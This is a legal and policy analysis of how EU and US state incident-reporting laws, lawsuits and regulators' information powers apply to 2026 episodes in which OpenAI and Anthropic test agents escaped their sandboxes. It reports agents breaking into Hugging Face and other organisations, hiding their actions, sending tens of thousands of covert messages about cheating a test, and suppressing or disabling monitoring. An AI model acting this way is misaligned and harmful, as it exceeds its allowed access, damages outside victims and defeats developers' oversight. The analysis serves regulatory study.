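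When OpenAI disclosed the incident, it named two models, which City & State Pennsylvania (2026) identifies as GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable" pre-release model. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* makes clear that only the second was unreleased. But OpenAI was testing a version of Sol that customers could not buy. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the researchers had switched off the filters that block high-risk hacking in the company's products. In August, OpenAI said that several models had been involved and that an internal research model with reduced safeguards had played the main part.

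Officials have not always distinguished between these facts. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI, and the office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the company "released" an experimental model. OpenAI had not released it in the sense that matters for most of the duties in these laws.

Nobody was physically hurt. Hugging Face said that the only customer content the agents accessed was five data sets, which appeared to be connected with hacking tests, and that other customers' models and data were unaffected. The company still had to investigate an intrusion into its production systems.

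Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs. It found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the live systems of three outside organisations, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. These tests were also meant to be isolated. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and dates the earliest tests to April. Anthropic had announced Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 by the time it disclosed the breaches, but it may have tested either one before release.

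The public first learned of the attack from Hugging Face, the victim, which announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken in. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* points out that, by OpenAI's own account, the company did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. Anthropic made its disclosure on 30 July.

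On 31 July, European officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the European Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. A day earlier, Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, had quoted a European business group's complaint that Europe's response "has been silence". The Commission had been in contact with OpenAI but had not said so.

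### Definitions and deadlines

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office but sets no deadline in days. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires a report "without undue delay". Companies that have signed the Code of Practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, accept fixed deadlines under Commitment 9 of its Safety and Security chapter.

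Arnold and Llerena note that the three state laws define "critical safety incident" identically, so the states differ only in how quickly they require a report.

| Rules | What a developer must report | Deadline | In force in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An incident that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay | Yes, but the Commission could not yet impose fines |
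| Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | The same outcomes, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for the rest | Yes, for signatories |
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | No |
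| Illinois Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | No |

OpenAI knew of its models' role by 21 July. If the incident was reportable, the company had until 26 July to report it under the Code and until 5 August in California. New York's 72-hour deadline would have been 24 July, had the law been in force.

New York's deadline is stricter than the Code's for a cyberattack, which signatories have five days to report, but looser for an attack that seriously disrupts a power grid, which they must report within two days. Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* is therefore only partly right to present New York's deadline as more demanding than anything in Europe. A short deadline also has little effect if few incidents meet the definition.

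In California the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and under the Code it starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. This is reasonable because developers cannot report what they do not know, but it also gives developers with poor monitoring more time. Anthropic's earliest tests took place in April, but it found the breaches only when it reviewed its records in July, and no deadline would have started without that review.

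### Hugging Face under the state definition

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

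The July attack does not qualify under the "loss of control" heading because no one was injured, although the phrase describes it exactly in ordinary language. Hundreds of agents left the place where OpenAI had put them and spent days in another company's systems. The injury condition produces some odd results. If an escaped model shut down a hospital's appointment system, its developer would have to report a loss of control only if a patient was physically harmed as a result.

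The stolen-weights category has the same condition, and in any case the agents were attacking someone else's computers. The harm was also far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which leaves only the deception category.

Arnold and Llerena examined this category in July and thought OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. They could not tell whether the agents had deceived anyone. An agent that uses every available means to finish a task may break the rules without hiding it, and the public accounts at the time did not mention concealment.

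The August investigations filled part of that gap. They found that the agents had tried to hide what they had done, and California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) mentions more than 70,000 secret messages about how to cheat in the test. This makes deception easier to argue than it was in July, but doesn't settle the question, because the statute requires deception "against the frontier developer". Agents that hid only from Hugging Face's security staff would not meet that requirement. Messages on a channel that OpenAI had not approved are better evidence of deception against OpenAI, although the company could say that it wasn't watching the channel.

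SB 53 also makes an exception for deception that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Researchers deliberately build situations that might lead a model to lie to its supervisors, and without the exception they would have to report the results they were looking for. The exception probably does not help OpenAI, because its test measured hacking ability, and Arnold and Llerena saw no sign that OpenAI had designed it to provoke deception, let alone an attack on a real company.

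Suppose, though, that OpenAI had been running a deception test when the agents escaped. It could then argue that anything deceptive they did, even on a stranger's servers, happened in the context of an evaluation designed to elicit deception. The state could reply that the evaluation ended when the agents left the sandbox. The statute does not resolve this, which matters because a developer should most expect a model to try to evade its controls during a deception test.

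The hardest condition to meet is that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider the break-in far from causing mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. They add that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential consequences of its actions, so if any gain in capability were enough, the condition would exclude nothing. A reasonable answer is that the condition concerns the risk an incident reveals, not the damage it does, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision. That is what happened here, over several days and without the developer noticing. On the evidence available since August, a cautious lawyer would probably have advised OpenAI to report.

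A later finding may fit the statute better than the Hugging Face attack does. In October OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Subverting the developer's monitoring is close to the statute's wording, and the agents were in use rather than in an evaluation designed to make them deceive. The state would still have to show that the agents used deceptive techniques and that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

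Under SB 53, the developer has to do all this analysis alone before it sends anything. Arnold and Llerena object that this order is backwards, since a report is supposed to give officials the information they need to judge whether an incident was serious. If the developer decides that it must report, the report can contain little more than the date and a brief summary.

New York and Illinois copied the definition, so they will have the same problem from January 2027. Their 72-hour deadline will give a developer less time to work out whether its model's behaviour was deceptive.

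### Hugging Face under the European definition

The European definition is broader in one respect. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that an incident is serious if a system's malfunction leads "directly or indirectly" to one of the listed outcomes, so other causes can come in between. Agent Liability EU lists those outcomes, which include serious harm to property and breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. An incident can therefore be serious even if no one is killed or injured, and the developer does not have to decide whether its model deceived anyone.

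It is still unclear whether the Hugging Face attack meets the definition. The agents read data and used the company's computers without permission, but Hugging Face did not report that they destroyed anything. Serious harm to property might include an intrusion into a company's production systems, or it might require physical damage or lost data. If the five data sets contained personal information, the attack might also have breached data protection rules, which protect a fundamental right. The data sets' apparent connection with hacking tests makes it less likely that they did.

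The Code is much clearer because it explicitly mentions serious cybersecurity breaches and cyberattacks. It also covers serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, including training. OpenAI had agreed to those terms. The Code cannot expand the Act's definition, but a signatory would find it hard to justify ignoring the Code.

In their October article, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch call the Hugging Face incident reportable but say future ones may not be. They also note that OpenAI told the AI Office about it. The Act's wording gives some support to both claims. One of the models was already on sale, so OpenAI was a provider with a duty to report serious incidents involving it. The breach had an identifiable victim with customers in the EU and was serious by any ordinary standard. If a future incident involved only in-house models, the duty to report would depend on the disputed question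 of whether such a model can be on the market. An incident that caused no damage might not be "serious", however alarming the model's behaviour was.

Several of OpenAI's other incidents lack one or both of these features. On 18 September Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the company had not filed a formal report about its agents' activity in May on RubyGems, an online software registry. The independent security researchers who made the episode public said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

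A Commission spokesperson confirmed that there had been no formal report on RubyGems. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly. That seems fair, although one company's choices are weak evidence of what the law requires. As Euractiv points out, the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be.

The 20 September episode is an even better example of what Bastians and Herbosch expect. California alleges that an agent running on an unidentified internal research model left its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours. If that account is right, OpenAI's improved controls failed to contain a very capable model. Yet the model was not on sale, and no one has identified any damage. On a narrow reading, the Act would not require a report, and SB 53 would require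 one only if the agent had deceived OpenAI and shown a greater risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI notified the AI Office about Hugging Face, but that does not prove that the Act applied. Under the Commission's reporting template for models with systemic risk, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company can send one and argue later that the Act did not apply.

### The dispute over coverage

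That dispute became public in October, when Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports what each side told Euronews.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks its drafters never considered escaping agents, and that it is a stretch to say a developer has put an agent into service because it escaped during a test. An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes "and then it has an impact on the EU market". According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from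 a laboratory.

Zhang Ying, a legal commentator, reads the Act much as Scannell does. In *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026), she argues that its definitions of "general-purpose model", "provider" and "placing on the market" together seem to leave unreleased models outside the duties to evaluate, secure and report. She considers this a structural flaw.

Scannell is right about "putting into service", because OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face or intend them to go there. The official's test, however, is hard to find in the Act. Article 2 does not cover everyone whose model affects the Union market. The comparison with a virus explains why the Commission would like such a rule, but it is weak evidence that one exists.

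The Commission has a stronger argument that does not depend on the escape. GPT-5.6 Sol was already a commercial product, and the exclusion for testing lasts only until a model reaches the market. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider's later work on a model counts as part of that model, so switching off Sol's filters did not make it a new research prototype. If Sol was on sale in the Union, OpenAI already had to assess its systemic risks and report serious incidents involving it. Scannell's objection is much weaker for a model already on sale there.

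OpenAI could respond that the research model did most of the damage. The Commission would then need to show that OpenAI had placed that model on the market in some other way, for example by giving European staff a system built on it. The outcome might therefore depend on what each model did in July, or on who at OpenAI had access to the research model, though neither fact has much to do with how dangerous the test was. For Anthropic, the same questions arise separately for each of its three breaches, since the models differed.

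The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, but it could not enforce the duties for these models until 2 August. A company could therefore object to a fine for conduct that had ended before that date. The objection would be weaker if the company still had not filed a required report in August or September.

The AI Office judged the information that both companies had volunteered to be insufficient, and used its power to demand more. By mid-October the Commission had found no violation and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx.

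### Laws that apply before a model is sold

A person who broke into Hugging Face to steal test answers would have committed a crime, whatever software they used. Zhang makes this point about the July attack and suggests that the two companies' later cooperation distracted people from it. Computer-misuse laws apply whether or not anyone has sold the tool. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act bans unauthorised access to computers, and federal law and the laws of EU countries contain similar offences.

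However, these laws usually require intent or knowledge. OpenAI wanted its models to attack targets inside the sandbox and took some steps to keep them there. An AI agent is not a legal person, so its "intention" to enter Hugging Face's servers does not count. A prosecutor or plaintiff has to show that the company or its staff had the required state of mind, which is much easier if they knew that agents were already reaching outside systems and let the tests continue.

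To win a negligence claim, a victim does not have to prove intent, only that the developer owed it reasonable care, failed to take it and thereby caused a loss. The developer's best defence would be that nobody could have foreseen what the models did. That defence gets weaker with each incident, because a developer that has read about the Hugging Face attack can hardly claim that the next one was unforeseeable. California courts often refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial losses, so a company that had only paid for an investigation might recover nothing, while one whose data the agents had destroyed would have a better claim.

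Data protection law can impose a reporting duty on the victim. Under the GDPR, an organisation that suffers a breach of personal data must normally notify its data protection authority within 72 hours. If an escaped agent copied a European company's customer records, that company might have to report the breach before it was clear whether the AI Act applied to the developer. Agent Liability EU notes that a report under one of these laws does not replace a report under the other.

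General law is also limited because someone has to bring the case. An authority is responsible for enforcing each of the three state AI laws and the AI Act, but a negligence claim is left to the injured party. Hugging Face indicated that it would not take legal action. In September, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy the company.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Tyler Whitmer decided after that announcement that "somebody" should sue. He founded the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which filed a complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. LASST is seeking an order barring OpenAI's agents from accessing other people's systems without permission and requiring the company to change its development practices.

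LASST relies on California's computer-access statute, but only the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data can sue for damages under that statute. The group therefore uses the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows claims over business practices that break other laws. A private plaintiff under that law must have lost money or property, and LASST says it meets this requirement because it had to divert resources from its normal work to explain the incident to regulators and the public. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health*. The association had spent staff time countering a practice that threatened its existing mission, and the court required only that the spending be separate from the lawsuit.

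The group must also address intent. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports the group's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control without proper safeguards. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Whitmer has said his reasoning would apply equally to incidents at other AI companies, so Anthropic has an interest in the result.

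On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a much larger case. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. If California can prove this, it will be very hard to argue that nobody could have predicted the attack.

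The state makes two claims. The first, under the Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents enter outside systems without authorisation. OpenAI had assured people that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, so the accusation of misleading the public treats a description of internal work as a possible deception, much like the FTC's case against Zoom. The second claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of a whole community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises the state's argument that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

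The complaint's heading cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53. The state could still try to use a violation of SB 53 as the unlawful practice behind its first claim. But it does not need to prove that the July attack was a critical safety incident, or that any model was on sale.

Bonta also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. The higher figure is OpenAI's own count and does not mean 80 successful attacks. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and to its stronger safeguards. The fact that other laboratories share the problem may be a good argument for a general rule, but it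 is a weak defence against a claim that OpenAI's own precautions were inadequate or its statements untrue.

California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of this size. A court might count the violations differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The injunction would probably matter more, because a judge could use it to set conditions for how OpenAI isolates and monitors its tests, including tests of models that it never sells. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken California law or created a public nuisance.

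## How regulators find out what happens inside

California sued OpenAI over an attack that the victim had already made public. If an in-house model causes no damage outside the company, officials may have no reason to investigate and no clear right to ask about it.

### The circular problem

Kwon and Casper describe the difficulty as circular. A regulator normally establishes that its law covers an activity, then demands information, checks compliance and enforces the rules. With an in-house model, it may be unable to take the first step. To show that the law applies, it needs to know how much computation went into the model, what the model can do and how staff use it, but it cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

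Outsiders can examine a released model. But suppose a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, uses it only to trade shares, and never mentions it in public. An official might guess from the company's chip orders that it had trained something large, but would have no model to test or users to interview.

Under the federal bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, officials would first have to know which company to ask for its code and weights. Kwon and Casper think a company could ignore the bill's disclosure rules for years without anyone finding out, unless an employee spoke up or the company released the system.

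The problem is smaller for the best-known developers, since officials don't need legal powers to learn that OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models. But they lack information about the particular models those companies use in-house. The table lists the main tools for getting it.

| Tool | Where | What sets it off | What officials get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | New York, Illinois | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | The developer's identity and contacts |
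| Summaries of internal risk | California, New York, Illinois | The calendar | The developer's account of its own assessments |
| Whistleblower protection | California, Illinois, Connecticut | An employee's decision to report | Whatever the employee knows |
| Independent audit | Illinois | The calendar | An outsider's report on compliance |
| Request for information | EU | A decision by the Commission | Documents and answers |
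| Model evaluation | EU | Inadequate answers, or signs of systemic risk | Access to the model |

### Registration and summaries

From January 2027, large frontier developers must file their New York disclosure statements with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and renew them every two years. A similar rule takes effect in Illinois the same month. According to National Law Review, developers there must give their corporate identity, their business locations in the state, some information about their owners and the names of their regulatory contacts. A developer that fails to file, or to correct false information, can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

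Registration partly solves this problem, because the company has to come forward before any official asks. Failing to register is itself an offence, so the state does not have to prove that the company used its model dangerously. But the filing identifies the developer and not its models, as Kwon and Casper point out. An official who reads it learns whom to call, but not how many unreleased models the company has. The duty also applies only to large developers, so a start-up with a frontier model and $40 million in revenue can stay off both registers. California has no register, so its officials have to identify developers themselves.

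The quarterly summaries of internal risk deal more directly with the models, but officials cannot check them. Kwon and Casper stress that the California and New York laws require only summaries, not the evaluation data, methods or raw incident logs. If a developer writes that its research agent "showed no ability to evade monitoring", the reader cannot tell whether it ran ten tests or ten thousand, or whether the agent had its usual tools. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk may deter outright lies, but it does little to prevent vague summaries.

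Singer, Bateman and colleagues are more optimistic about California, whose approach they describe as letting government bodies verify what companies claim. Kwon and Casper find no independent verification mechanism in the law. The disagreement is partly about timing, since the Carnegie report also says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents. For now, the parts of California's approach that rely on trusting companies are much better developed than the parts that verify their claims.

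Incident reports in California and New York must state whether the incident involved internal use. Officials may learn of an in-house model from these reports, but only after something has gone wrong.

### Employees who report

An employee can tell the state about a model that isn't in any register or summary. California's SB 53 requires large developers to let certain employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and to send them monthly updates on the investigation. The law protects employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents.

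This definition leaves out many people who might notice a problem. Suppose an engineer who maintains the billing software sees that a research agent has been copying files to an outside server. She does not manage catastrophic risk, so SB 53's special rules probably do not protect her. California's general employment law protects workers who report what they believe is a violation of the law, but under SB 53 the developer's own framework determines much of what is allowed.

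Illinois bans retaliation against covered employees who report violations of its Act or conduct that poses a substantial risk to public safety by creating a catastrophic AI risk. Large developers there must also set up anonymous reporting channels and tell staff about their rights. Connecticut's narrower law also protects whistleblowers, according to Tam. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, according to Kwon and Casper, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law.

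Whistleblowing works only if an insider notices the problem, realises that it matters legally and accepts the risk to their career. Legal protection helps only with the last of these, and only partly, because an employee who wins a retaliation case may still struggle to find another job in a small industry. Such protection also cannot expose a problem that no insider has noticed, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI did not know about until the victim told it.

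### Audits

Illinois will be the first of the three states to require outside audits. From 1 January 2028, or within 90 days of becoming a large frontier developer, a company must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have proven expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflict of interest. The audit report must assess whether the developer substantially complies with the Act and whether its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

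An auditor can answer questions that a summary leaves open. If a developer's framework requires a review before an agent may change live code, the auditor can ask for the date of the review and compare it with the date the agent got access. The auditor can do the same for a model the company has never released, because the framework must cover internal use.

But the auditor measures the company against the Act and its own framework. A developer that promises little can pass easily, even if its model is dangerous. Like the quarterly summaries, an annual audit can be out of date, since a model that changes every night may be very different by the time the report appears. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for financial audits, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient. Few organisations have the expertise that Illinois requires, and several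 of those already work for the developers.

### Requests and evaluations under the AI Act

The EU relies less on regular reports about in-house models than on its power to request information. Kwon and Casper note that if a model never reaches the market, the AI Office receives no Model Report and mainly gets the developer's safety framework, which describes the developer's procedures at a high level.

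Under the current text of the Act's *Article 91*, as reproduced by the European Commission, the Commission may ask a provider for the documents it has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, or for any additional information needed to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission sends a request. In the request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they write. The Act's scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its own work.

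The circular problem arises again here because the Commission can send the request only to a "provider", and a company that has never placed a general-purpose model on the EU market is not one. The share-trading company could ignore a letter from the AI Office, at least until the Office showed that the company's model counted as being on the market.

OpenAI and Anthropic cannot use that argument, because they already sell models in the Union. They could still argue that a question about an unreleased research model is not "necessary" to assess their compliance. The better view is that the Commission may ask enough to find out whether the Act covers the model, for example whether staff in Dublin use it. Otherwise a provider could avoid questions about a model by asserting that the Act does not cover it.

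If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. An implementing regulation of July 2026, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), sets out how this works:

1. The Commission adopts a decision that specifies the access it needs and the deadline. This can include the weights, the source code, the computers that run the model and the ability to change the model's state during a test.
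2. The provider must give that access without restrictions that would seriously hamper the evaluation. The Commission can ask for everything that the provider's own employees can use, and more.
3. The Commission can make the provider switch off any logging that would let it trace what the evaluators do, where this is needed to protect the evaluation.
4. The Commission may appoint outside experts. It considers their ties to AI companies, including any contract with a provider in at least the preceding 12 months, and the provider can object to the choice.

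The Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later versions of a model as the same model, so evaluators could probably insist on testing a released model with its filters off. The provider could again dispute that the Act applies to a research model that has never been on sale.

According to Mondaq, Article 75a also lets the AI Office inspect a provider's premises and interview people when the provider of an AI system also built the underlying model. A research agent that staff use in the Union seems to be such a system, so this power is the closest the Act comes to having inspectors on site, as nuclear plants do. But the Act places few duties on a coding agent, so the Office might struggle to say which breach it was investigating.

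Regulators need staff to use these powers. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, while The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* puts the total at about 125. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told that paper's news agency that staffing was nowhere near enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

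### The first requests

The Commission used Article 91 within weeks of gaining the power on 2 August 2026. On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq dates the requests to Saturday 29 August, but that is probably when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, announced them. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions a LinkedIn post she wrote about them that weekend.

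The first of two sets of questions concerned safety and went to the developers of the most advanced models. Nemko Digital reports that the Commission asked how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' advice and how they monitor a model after release. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. That question concerns testing and internal use at least as much as the product on sale.

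The second set, on copyright, went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

Accounts differ on how many companies received each set of questions. Mondaq writes that the copyright questions alone went to more than 30. Virkkunen, quoted in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, said about 10 companies received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions. Her numbers add up to roughly the total the Commission's spokesman gave, so Mondaq seems to have mistaken that total for the number of companies that received the copyright questions.

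According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, the Commission at first named none of the recipients. Virkkunen later confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, but she has not published a full list.

The requests are legally binding but preliminary, and do not by themselves open formal proceedings. On 9 November Virkkunen said in Lisbon that every company had replied to the safety questions and that the AI Office was analysing the answers. On 6 November the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions, about the summer's break-ins. According to the Diário de Notícias article *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had taken place in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed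 since.

She said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the reason for the second round was that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. A binding request does not solve that problem, because a company can only hand over what it knows.

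The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that escape control, according to the European Commission. The panel also discussed how well people can monitor models and what happens if AI begins to improve itself. The Commission was still questioning the two companies on 24 November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Virkkunen had said that the Commission could open investigations next.

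### What a breach can cost

A provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer faces the same maximum fine as one that neglects its safety duties. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives the limit as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million.

Take a developer with a turnover of €20 billion:

3% × €20 billion = €600 million

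The limit is €600 million, since that is 40 times the fixed amount. In California the same company would face at most $1 million per violation, or about 0.005% of its turnover. If a euro is worth at least a dollar, the state would have to prove at least 600 violations to reach the European figure.

The comparison is a poor guide to what companies will actually pay. The Commission must set each fine according to how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and a first penalty would probably be far below the limit. A large maximum also won't deter a company that expects to escape detection. The implementing regulation partly allows for late discoveries by giving the Commission five years from the end of a continuing breach to impose a fine.

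In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens proceedings. For instance, it can keep a model off the market if it has provisionally found a breach and sees a risk of serious harm. This is a powerful threat to a company about to sell a model, but a company that only wants to use the model in its own research loses nothing if the model is kept off the market.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

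An authority whose law does not mention AI can avoid the circular problem. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios (*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, 2026).

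The FTC can demand documents and written answers from most American businesses while it investigates unfair or deceptive practices. It can do so without knowing how much computation a model used or whether anyone outside the company has access to the model. If a developer has told customers that it tests all its models in isolation, the FTC can ask for the test records, including records for unreleased models.

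The FTC focuses on consumers and competition, however, so it has little to investigate in a research agent that the company has never described to anyone. The information it gathers also tends to stay confidential unless the case ends in a complaint or a settlement. California's lawsuit could make more public, because each side in a civil case can demand relevant records from the other and may use them at trial.

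### Access that companies volunteer

Much of what governments know about the newest models comes from access that companies gave voluntarily. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. In spring 2026, when Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to selected partners, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body that had tested it directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

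Voluntary access can go further than the law because it does not depend on a legal definition, so the British institute did not have to show that Mythos was on the market. But the company decides who gets access. In May OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without getting access. Anthropic did offer access to the EU's cybersecurity agency. The New Indian Express reports that it took the EU months to test Mythos, following American export control orders, and that an unnamed EU official admitted this could happen again.

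Since August the European Commission has been able to demand access to models covered by the Act. But a binding Commission decision does not lift an American export ban, and a developer that could not comply with both would probably obey its home government first.

Some developers have promised to let outsiders work inside the company. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

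An evaluator who works beside the staff could notice things that would not appear in a quarterly summary, such as a new tool that a team has just connected. How much this helps a regulator depends on the terms of the arrangement. Evaluators would be something like inspectors if they may choose their own tests and warn an authority without the company's permission, but closer to consultants if the company can veto their reports or end the arrangement at will.

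The federal government has also preferred voluntary measures. Tam mentions a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the Accord on 29 September. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but nobody can enforce it in court, according to the Associated Press and NDTV Profit. It could still gain some legal force indirectly, because if a company falsely told its customers that it followed the Accord, the FTC could test that claim.

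### Trade secrets and security

Developers have two main reasons for limiting officials' access. One is to protect trade secrets. Companies develop their training and testing methods through years of expensive research, and a competitor could learn a great deal from an evaluation file. Kwon and Casper accept this interest as legitimate and add that secrets can get out through public records laws as well as leaks.

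The laws deal with that concern fairly well. California exempts the internal-use summaries from public disclosure, and Illinois lets developers redact their audit reports. In the EU, outside experts must keep what they learn confidential and follow security protocols throughout their appointment. If the Commission uses a developer's documents in a case against another company, it can black out the secrets or show the full text only to named outside advisers. Kwon and Casper point out that banking, nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators have long handled valuable secrets, although they admit that secure facilities and qualified staff are hard to arrange.

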